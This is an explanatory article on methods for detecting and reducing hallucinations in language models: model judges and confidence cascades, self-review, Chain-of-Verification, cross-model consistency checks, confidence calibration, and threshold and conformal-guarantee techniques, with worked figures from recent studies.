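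The same problem can occur when a check uses the right document but the wrong passage. The Missouri decision described the camping ban before striking it down, so a check against that description alone would support the claim that camping was a crime. In Abridge's example, if the search found only the patient's first remark, the check would support "Prozac". Longer passages reduce this risk but make each check slower and more expensive.

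Checking claims one by one also can't reveal what an answer leaves out. Suppose the help article promised half pay only after an agent had approved the photo. The claims "take a photo" and "you can get half pay" would both pass, but the driver might leave without waiting for approval. The check can't reveal that the search fetched the wrong article either, so DoorDash's reviewers assess the choice of article separately from the accuracy of the reply. The company also rewrites articles whose wording causes errors in the model's replies.

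## Using a second model as judge: five cheap graders against GPT-6 Sol

DoorDash's assistant sends a reply to its grader model only when a cheaper check flags it, which saves money but misses some errors. A recent kind of grader, the decision model, may be cheap enough to check every answer. It receives a question, the text to judge and a list of permitted verdicts, and returns a probability for each verdict without writing any text. For a reply about delivery pay, it might return 0.83 for "hallucination" and 0.17 for "no hallucination".

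*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with five decision models: Perplexity's Decider, TypeSafe AI's Jev, Liquid AI's d1, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol also had to return a verdict with probabilities and no explanation.

### Five kinds of error

The test had 9,852 items from six existing datasets. Each item was labeled for only one type of error, so an item without that error could still contain another. The graders received a source document only when checking whether the answer conflicted with it. They judged factual errors using only what they had learned in training.

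Liu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of clean items passed. The checker in the example with 1,000 answers caught 80% of hallucinations and passed 85% of clean answers, so it would score 82.5%. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because about 70% of the items on instructions broke one. A grader that flagged every item would score about 70% on plain accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy.

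| Type of error | Items | Best decision model | Its score | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 1,621 | Decider | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Invents or overstates facts | 1,616 | GPT-6 Luna | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Conflicts with the source | 2,675 | Decider | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 1,646 | Decider | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Breaks an instruction | 2,294 | Decider | 71.1% | 78.9% |

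The cheap graders did about as well as GPT-6 Sol at comparing a claim with a text, but did worse when they had to follow an argument or check a list of constraints. Jev scored 82.5% on source conflicts but only 61.8% on instructions.

The two rows on factual errors probably overstate every grader's performance, because each pools two datasets. In FAVABench, people marked errors that ChatGPT and Llama had made on their own, while in HADTest, GPT-4o had inserted an error on purpose. On contradictions of known facts, the Decider scored 65.2% on FAVABench and 76.8% on HADTest, but 78.9% on the two together. The pooled score can exceed both because most of the hallucinations came from FAVABench, where the Decider flags many answers, and most of the clean answers came from HADTest, where it flags few. FAVABench is closer to what an application faces, and no grader scored above 71% on it for either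 kind of factual error.

### Equal scores, opposite errors

The items on source conflicts come from RAGTruth, a dataset of answers from six older models in which annotators marked the unsupported passages. The first three columns of figures below cover those items, and the last two are averages over the whole test.

| Grader | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 items | Delay |
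|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.02 | 0.31 s |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.05 | 0.27 s |
| d1 | 41% | 7% | 75.8% | $0.04 | 0.33 s |
| Clef | 60% | 3% | 68.2% | $0.26 | 0.51 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 70% | 64.0% | $0.11 | 0.26 s |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $3.13 | 2.10 s |

The Decider and GPT-6 Sol have the same balanced accuracy but would behave very differently in an application. Suppose each checks the generator that gets 300 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the application withholds every answer the judge flags.

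| | Decider | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers stopped, of 300 | 206 | 282 |
| Right answers blocked, of 700 | 22 | 202 |
| Coverage | 77% | 52% |
| Wrong among delivered answers | 12.2% | 3.4% |
| Worth using above an error penalty of | 0.11 | 0.71 |

GPT-6 Sol stops 77 more errors than the Decider but also blocks 179 more right answers, so it is better only if an error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the generator got only 50 answers wrong, that ratio would rise to 19. A developer could also make the Decider stricter by flagging answers at a lower probability than 0.5, the cut-off that Liu and colleagues used throughout.

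The breakdown by generator is a stronger reason for caution. On RAGTruth answers written by Llama 2 models, the Decider scored 85% and GPT-6 Sol 78%. On answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the Decider scored 54%, barely above chance, and GPT-6 Sol 80%. If the Decider's false-alarm rate stayed near 3%, it caught only about 11% of the hallucinations in that group. This is probably because better models make fewer and subtler errors. The Decider caught 96% of answers with three or more unsupported passages but 57% of those with one, while GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of those with one. The tie at 82.7% is therefore poor evidence that a cheap grader is good enough for an application built on a current model.

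### How much a grader's confidence is worth

All six graders were overconfident on average. For Jev, d1, Clef and the Decider, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points. The gap was 16 points for GPT-6 Sol and 18 for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors.

Liu and colleagues also calculated an AUROC for the confidence scores, which here is the chance that a random correct verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one. It averaged between 0.67 and 0.73 for the decision models and was lowest for broken instructions, at 0.64. The size of the overconfidence depended much more on the dataset than on the model, so a team that wants to rely on a grader's probabilities has to check them on its own data.

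### Passing doubtful verdicts to another model

A confidence cascade uses this imperfect signal to decide when to ask for a second verdict. Liu and colleagues built theirs entirely from decision models:

1. The decision model with the best balanced accuracy for the type of error judges every item.
2. It passes a set share of the items, those with the lowest confidence, to the second-best model. Its other verdicts are final.
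3. The second-best model judges what it receives and passes a set share of that to the third-best.
4. The third model's verdict is final.

They tried passing on between 0% and 50% of items at each of the two stages, which gives 36 combinations for each type of error, and reported the best. For source conflicts, the Decider passed 20% of items to Jev, and the third model was not used. This raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, for about 5 cents per 1,000 items. With the best settings, the cascade matched or beat GPT-6 Sol on three of the five error types at 1–3% of its cost.

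That headline result is optimistic because Liu and colleagues picked the best of 36 settings on the same items they used to score it, and some settings will look good by luck. So they also split the items into five parts, chose the best setting on four and scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

| Type of error | Best single decision model | Cascade, best setting | Cascade, separate test items | Lead over GPT-6 Sol on separate items (95% interval) |
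|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 0.1 (−2.3 to 2.5) |
| Invents or overstates facts | 82.7% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 2.3 (−0.2 to 4.8) |
| Conflicts with the source | 82.7% | 84.6% | 84.2% | 1.6 (−0.1 to 3.2) |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% | −3.9 (−5.8 to −1.8) |
| Breaks an instruction | 71.1% | 71.8% | 71.4% | −7.4 (−9.7 to −5.0) |

The accuracy hardly falls, but every interval for a lead over GPT-6 Sol now includes zero. The gains over the best single decision model remain on the first three types. These figures are slightly inflated, because the three models were still chosen and ordered using the full set of items. A majority vote among the same three models did worse than the cascade on every type, because two weaker graders could outvote the strongest.

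A cascade can also end with a model more expensive than Sol. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence reached a threshold and otherwise asked GPT-6 Astra. On 3,000 short answers that the judges checked against supplied evidence, a threshold of 0.9 sent 17% to GPT-6 Astra, and the cascade kept 99.8% of that model's accuracy for 20% of its fee. They then ran a live test on harder material, 570 pairs of answers in which the judge had to pick the correct one. They chose the thresholds beforehand, using 100 labelled pairs for each of the two datasets. The cascade and GPT-6 Astra alone both scored 90.2%, but the cascade sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra, so it saved only a quarter of the fee.

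Too few labelled examples can produce a bad threshold. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, their 96 labelled pairs gave a threshold of 0.7. That threshold worked on ordinary preference questions but lost 4.8 points on the difficult ones, which made up only 32 of the 96 pairs.

A second verdict helps only if the second model is right where the first is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the errors Jev made most confidently when grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts against a list of criteria. On those errors, three inexpensive language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. Cascades from Jev to those models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with ideal thresholds. The overlap seems smaller for source conflicts. In Liu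 and colleagues' test, the Decider and GPT-6 Sol were both wrong on only 4% of items.

### What sways a judge

Judges can respond to features of an answer that are unrelated to its truth. Li and colleagues showed each judge pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed Jev's choice in 11.1% of pairs on a hard set of 350, compared with 0.9% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4.1 mini favoured the answer shown first, choosing the first answer in both orders for 83 of those pairs and the second in both orders for 16. Asking twice with the order reversed exposes these cases and costs little with a decision model.

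Jev also picked the better answer less often when the worse one was more elaborate (76.6% of the time, compared with 85.4% when both had the same style). GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. This matters for hallucinations because an invented answer can be as detailed and well formatted as a true one.

The most serious weakness appeared when judges had no source to check against. Li and colleagues asked Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 to find hallucinations in 200 general chatbot responses that people had already labelled. The three models agreed with the labels on 53.5–56% of the responses, which is close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 91–96%. They agreed with about 69% of the labels on 400 summaries, which they could compare with the original documents. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the labels. A researcher rechecked 26 short answers from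 the same benchmark where both Jev and GPT-6 Astra had disagreed with the label, and found that the evidence didn't support the label in 24.

### A model reviewing itself

The simplest judge to set up is the model that wrote the answer. An application can show the model its answer, ask it to look for problems and have it answer again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on grade-school maths (GSM8K), commonsense multiple-choice questions (CommonSenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). In a second version of the test, the program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as the model got the question right.

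| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | After reviews that stop at a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Earlier papers had reported gains like those in the last column, but applications don't have the correct answers needed to get them. Without those answers, two reviews took five model calls and made every result in the table worse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right. Asking a model to look for problems may also push it to change its answer, and the wrong options on CommonSenseQA are plausible enough to switch to. Gentler wording reduced the damage for GPT-4 Turbo but didn't produce a gain.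 A debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0% with nine responses, but a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

These models are now three years old, and later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal reasoning). Llama-3.1-8B improved most on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%. Its starting score was far below what it normally gets, so the second prompt may just have made up for a poor first one.

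Zhang also found that when Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers on BoolQ, it corrected 122 wrong answers and spoiled 159 right ones. That was 35% of its errors and only 5.4% of its correct answers, but it had started at 89% accuracy, so it had far more correct answers to spoil. If the same rates held for a model that started at 60%, revision would add 0.40 × 35 = 14 points and remove 0.60 × 5.4 = 3.2. Reviewing every answer therefore becomes riskier as the generator gets better, unless the review improves too. Zhang didn't test commercial frontier models, and some of the reasoning models reached their token limit before finishing their reasoning.

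### Chain-of-Verification

Self-review has worked better for lists and biographies, where the model can turn each claim into a separate question. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions without seeing the draft.
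4. It rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list. Llama 65B got about 17% of entries right when listing people of a given profession born in a given city, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

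Hiding the draft matters because a model tends to repeat text already in its context. An automatic checker found that 55.9% of the facts in draft biographies were supported. This share rose to 60.8% when the model wrote the questions and answers in one go with the draft in view, and to 63.7% when it answered each question separately. An extra step comparing each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, to which ChatGPT tended to agree whether or not the fact was right. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) similarly reports that models corrected wrong claims more often when the prompt presented them as output from a tool.

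Chain-of-Verification loses some correct facts. The biographies shrank from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3, which works out to about half a correct fact lost and nearly four unsupported ones removed. The lists lost a larger share of their correct entries. The best version cut wrong entries from 2.95 per list to 0.68, but right ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. That is 0.09 right entries lost for each wrong one removed, so the trade is worthwhile unless a wrong entry matters less than about a tenth as much as a right one. The final lists were still only 36% correct.

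The method depends on the model knowing the fact when asked directly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the checks may confirm a wrong answer without outside data, particularly in specialised fields such as engineering. On the rarest facts in the biographies, a system that searched for documents still did better.

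A later test at Meta found much smaller benefits on reasoning problems. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tried ordinary self-review and Chain-of-Verification on eight open-weight models, using maths, science and commonsense questions. Neither method noticeably improved accuracy for Llama-70B or Qwen-32B. Having the models answer checking questions without seeing the solution raised the share of wrong solutions they caught from 55% to only 59%, with no more false alarms. When told which solutions were wrong, the models could often find the faulty step and continue correctly from there, so the main obstacle was recognising that a solution was wrong. Chain-of-Verification may work better for biographies because they break up into facts that can be checked separately, whereas a step in a proof depends on the steps before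 it.

### Comparing the answers of different models

FINCH-ZK, a system from Amazon Web Services, brings in other models both to find errors and to supply material for correcting them. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) describe how it works:

1. The program rewords the question in several ways and collects ten answers from different models.
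2. It splits the original answer into sentences.
3. A judge compares each sentence with each of the ten answers and scores it much as SelfCheckGPT does, from 0 for support to 1 for conflict. A weighted average gives the sentence's risk score.
4. A model rewrites only the doubtful sentences, using the judge's summary of what is wrong with them.
5. A last call revises the whole answer with the other models' answers at hand.

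In one example, a biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave Berkeley as the university where he earned his doctorate. The check passed ten of the 11 sentences, flagged that one and corrected the university to Brandeis. The last step then rewrote the biography and added awards, dates and other achievements, any of which could be wrong.

On FELM, a set of 847 human-labeled answers, 84% of the answers FINCH-ZK flagged contained an error, compared with 74% for an upgraded SelfCheckGPT. Both caught only about 53% of the answers with errors. Goel and colleagues tested correction on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.8% (eight questions) for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 68.2% to 76.8% (17 questions) for Llama 4 Maverick. Choosing Claude's most common answer from several samples reached 73.7%, only four questions fewer than FINCH-ZK.

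Variations on the Claude test suggest that the gain in accuracy required other models. When all ten extra answers came from Claude, accuracy stayed at 71.7%. With answers from different models, it fell to 69.7% using three and reached 78.8% using 20. The full system cost about 40 times as much as a single answer and took 3.4 times as long. Judging all the sentences in one call reduced the cost to about 25 times that of a single answer, with no loss of accuracy. The cheapest version cost 12 times as much as a single answer but used only three extra answers, so it may not improve accuracy.

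Goel and colleagues also used models to grade whole responses, and their results show the risk of trusting a judge. A grader with the official explanations rated 90.9% of Llama 4 Maverick's corrected responses accurate, although only 76.8% had the right option. Unless the program that extracted the chosen options missed some correct ones, the grader passed at least 14% of the responses despite a wrong final answer. Three people compared original and corrected answers to 50 everyday questions and preferred the corrected one in 84% of cases, but the corrected answers were also one and a half times as long. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among models can reinforce a shared error.

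## Scoring the model's confidence: the SimpleQA calibration test

A confidence score can come from the answer the application already has, while a judge needs at least one more model call and sampling methods need several. Withholding low-scoring answers helps only if more confident answers are more often correct. OpenAI tested this when it released SimpleQA, the question set Kalai and colleagues later used to test agreement between two attempts.

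### The 2024 test

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, measured confidence in two ways. First, they asked each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They sorted the answers into 15 bands by stated confidence and plotted each band's accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model's points would lie on a diagonal line.

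The models' accuracy rose with their stated confidence but stayed well below it. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini.

The second measure compares the frequency of a model's most common answer, over 100 runs of each question, with that answer's accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so an answer that appeared in 60 of the 100 runs was right about 60% of the time. The program matched answers by text, so it counted two phrasings of one answer separately, which probably made the models look less consistent than they were.

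The selection of questions exaggerates the models' overconfidence. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This removed many questions on which high confidence would have been justified. GPT-4o attempted 99% of the remaining questions and got 38% right.

Later tests found the same pattern on other sets of questions. In *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), every model was overconfident when it stated a confidence above 50%, and larger Qwen2.5 models were better calibrated than smaller ones. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) repeated the test with questions about software development. Accuracy again rose with confidence, and every model was overconfident.

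### Calibration of newer models

Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, uses a similar confidence prompt on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. It reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares four OpenAI models. The last column shows the error with each model's confidence replaced by a random number from 0 to 100.

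| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

The o3 model appears much better calibrated than o1, but it did not do significantly better than random numbers. It spread its confidence scores almost evenly over the range, with no clear relation to accuracy. When most answers are wrong, a model can reduce its calibration error just by stating lower confidence.

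The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* now lists calibration errors from 20 to 89. The most accurate model answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has an error of 39. A model with the same accuracy that stated 94% confidence on every question would have the same error, so this figure alone doesn't show that the top model's confidence is informative. The second most accurate model, at 46.5%, has the lowest error, 20. Most models have much higher errors. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces a May 2026 version of the table, which lists errors of 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 38 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

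But models are often underconfident on easy questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

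To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked the models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the real figure was 9.6%. The five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, against 15.0 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence grew by about 10 points for every 10-point rise in difficulty, which means its stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

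ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found better results for some recent models. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. An answer given 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875.

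Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, it would have scored 0.143, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's older 2.5 models.

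Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. In Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average in a chart-reading quiz, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 89%. A developer who switches models therefore can't keep the old confidence threshold.

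### Three scores for one answer

Asking for a number is one of three common ways to score a single answer. The other two use token probabilities.

The simplest score is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is 0.36. The product penalises long answers, since ten tokens at 0.9 each score only 0.35. The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* probabilities, corrects for this. It is 0.71 for the three-token answer (the cube root of 0.36) and 0.9 for the ten-token one.

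Neither version distinguishes uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about its phrasing. Suppose a model assigns a probability near 1 to 1931 as the year a bridge opened, but is equally likely to begin its answer with "It" or "The". The first token then has a probability of 0.5, which lowers the score even though the year isn't in doubt. The geometric mean can also hide uncertainty about the fact. If the year has a probability of 0.3 and the other 19 tokens have 0.99 each, the mean is 0.93. Using the lowest token probability would expose the doubtful year, but it would also flag the choice between "It" and "The". Short answers reduce both problems, so an application can ask for the bare fact first and score that.

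Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, note that these scores add no cost or delay, because the model has already computed the token probabilities. But many providers don't release those probabilities. Zong and colleagues could use them with Llama-3-8B but not with GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Self-evaluation, the P(True) method from the *Nature* study, avoids the problem of wording because it scores the model's judgement of whether its answer is true, not the tokens of the answer. If "True" has a probability of 0.62 and "False" has 0.31, the score is 0.62/(0.62 + 0.31) = 0.67. Kadavath and colleagues studied the method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and, according to Wei and colleagues' summary, found that models trained with more compute were better calibrated.

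Stated confidence is the only one of the three that works with every provider, because it needs only text, but it is also the coarsest. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that models default to a few scores, mostly high ones. If a model attaches "95%" to 40% of its answers, any threshold must accept or reject all of those answers together.

| Score | What the provider must supply | Extra work | Main weakness |
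|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities for every token in the answer | None | Reflects wording as well as facts |
| Self-evaluation | Probabilities for "True" and "False" | One short call | The model may repeat its own mistake |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more tokens | Often too high, with many ties |

### Why post-training distorts confidence

Pretraining tends to leave a model fairly well calibrated because it fits token probabilities to real text, and Kalai and colleagues point to evidence of this calibration. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, trains the model for other goals. Suppose a pretrained model gives one birthplace a 60% probability and another 40%, and its first choice is right in 60% of such cases. If post-training rewards right answers, the model earns the most reward by always naming its first choice. The probability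 it gives that choice moves towards 100%, but its accuracy stays at 60%.

This kind of miscalibration isn't always a fault. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should say "I don't know" instead of reproducing the spread of dates or places it learned in pretraining. But because of this miscalibration, a developer can't treat a token probability of 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right.

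*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people express confidence, but not how often they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence from models' hidden states. A simple calculation on these states gave a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, but the pattern behind that estimate was almost unrelated to the one behind the model's stated confidence. When the researchers adjusted the hidden states to bring stated confidence into line with the internal estimate, calibration error fell substantially. Developers need access to the model's internals to do this.

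Confidence scores from small models can be especially uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, when simply asked for a percentage, models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. On long scientific answers, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in models trained to follow instructions, and slightly better results in reasoning models. The results on SimpleQA were better, perhaps because one number can express confidence in a single fact more easily than in a long answer that is partly right.

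Stated confidence may still be the better choice for some models. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that it could be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback, though it was still too high when they simply asked for it. Xiong and colleagues (2024) also found that stated confidence was often too high, but that it was better calibrated in more capable models. In Zong and colleagues' test, token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence for Llama-3-8B. A developer with access to both should therefore compare them on the application's own questions.

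A test that counts hedged answers as hallucinations can also make a score look more useful than it is. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detectors flagged hedged answers more often than confident errors. Users can already see the doubt in an answer like "I'm not sure, but maybe 1931", so flagging it helps them less than flagging a confident error.

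### From a score to a threshold

To use a confidence score, a developer first needs a few hundred questions like those users ask, with the model's answers marked right or wrong. These labels show how often answers with a given score are right. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 80% of the time, the application can recalibrate the score by treating 95% as 80%.

When there are few labelled answers, fitting a single number is safer than fitting a separate correction for each score. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, *T*, which the developer chooses to best fit the labelled answers. Setting *T* = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a confidence of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 81% (4.4 to 1), and 99% becomes 91%. The temperature that controls random sampling uses the same formula but is a separate setting.

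Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, tried this on Jev, one of the decision models described earlier. Jev sorted each message into one of 77 categories and was right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, but only 44% when it was between 0.6 and 0.7. A temperature fitted on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. Labelling messages by category is easier than labelling open-ended answers, but the calculation would be the same.

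Temperature scaling makes confidence scores easier to interpret but doesn't change their order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged and can't help a filter catch more errors at the same coverage. A developer who only wants to hit a target error rate can skip it and choose the threshold directly from the labelled answers. In this hypothetical set of 500, the target is for at most 5% of delivered answers to be wrong.

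| Score | Answers | Wrong | Wrong among all answers at or above this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 100 | 8 | 4.0% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 100 | 18 | 7.5% |
| Below 0.80 | 100 | 45 | 15.0% |

A threshold of 0.90 meets the target and gives 60% coverage. But 12 errors in 300 answers are compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to 7%. A cautious developer would choose 0.95, where the upper end of the range is about 5%, and accept 40% coverage. Either way, the developer should check the threshold on separate labelled answers, because a threshold chosen for its results on one set will usually do a little worse on the next.

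The target applies to the average across all delivered answers. The model can meet it even though 8% of answers in the 0.90 to 0.95 band are wrong, because answers in the band above are more accurate. If the developer has set an error penalty instead of a target rate, they should check each band separately. A penalty of 9 requires 90% accuracy, which the 0.90 to 0.95 band meets with 92%. A penalty of 19 requires 95%, which only the top band meets.

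Filtering by confidence cannot meet every target error rate. In Zong and colleagues' test on GPT-5 mini, the stated-confidence filter that narrowly beat I-CALM caught 66% of the wrong answers and kept 82% of the right ones, but nearly a third of the answers it delivered were still wrong. The calibration error among the delivered answers was 20 points, so anyone choosing a threshold from the stated confidence alone would have misjudged the risk.

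A confidence threshold can also stop working when the questions or the prompt change. On Humanity's Last Exam, o3's stated confidence averaged 55%, but it was right 20% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Han and colleagues found that its stated confidence averaged 84% and it was right 97% of the time. A correction that lowered o3's confidence to fit the first test would make it even more underconfident on the second. Small changes to the prompt can also affect calibration. When Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence score, its calibration error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9, although it never gave the explanation.

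Training a model to report its confidence doesn't remove this risk. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other fields, it tracked how concentrated their answers were, so a model could still report high confidence in an error it would make consistently.

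The developer therefore has to keep labelling a random sample of delivered answers. If the expected error rate is 4%, a sample of 100 should contain about four errors, and ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The share of answers that pass the threshold is easier to monitor because it needs no labels. A sudden change in that share suggests that the questions or the model have changed, but a steady share doesn't prove that accuracy hasn't fallen.

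### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods choose the threshold to give a mathematical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto applied them to long answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their method splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below the threshold. With a chosen probability, all the remaining claims are correct.

Suppose a developer has nine labelled answers and wants that probability to be at least 80%:

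1. For each labelled answer, find the highest score that any false claim received, or write 0 if there are no false claims. Removing every claim at or below this score would leave only true ones.
2. Sort the nine numbers. Here they are 0, 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. Multiply the number of labelled answers plus one by the target probability, and round up. This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8.
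4. Take the eighth number, 0.70, as the threshold, and delete every claim in a new answer that scores 0.70 or less.

If a new answer has four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, the application keeps the first two.

This works even though nobody yet knows the score of the new answer's highest-scoring false claim. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. In eight of those places, it is no higher than the threshold, so the application deletes every false claim. The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or otherwise poor, but poor scores make the application delete more true claims.

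A stricter target needs more labels. For 90%, the developer would take the ninth number, 0.90. For 95%, step 3 gives 10, and there is no tenth number, so the only safe choice is to delete everything. To avoid that, the developer would need at least 19 labelled answers.

The 80% is also an average over all the sets of labelled answers the developer might have drawn. With nine labels, the true rate for a particular threshold has about a one-in-three chance of being below 68% or above 92%. With 999 labels, it has a 95% chance of being within about 2.5 points of 80%. The guarantee also doesn't cover usefulness, since an empty answer contains no false claims and counts as a success.

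The guarantee is easy to misread when the application withholds whole answers. For answers with a single claim, the method limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those whose answers are withheld. At a limit of 5%, up to 50 of 1,000 questions could get a wrong answer. If the application delivered only 200 answers, a quarter of them could be wrong.

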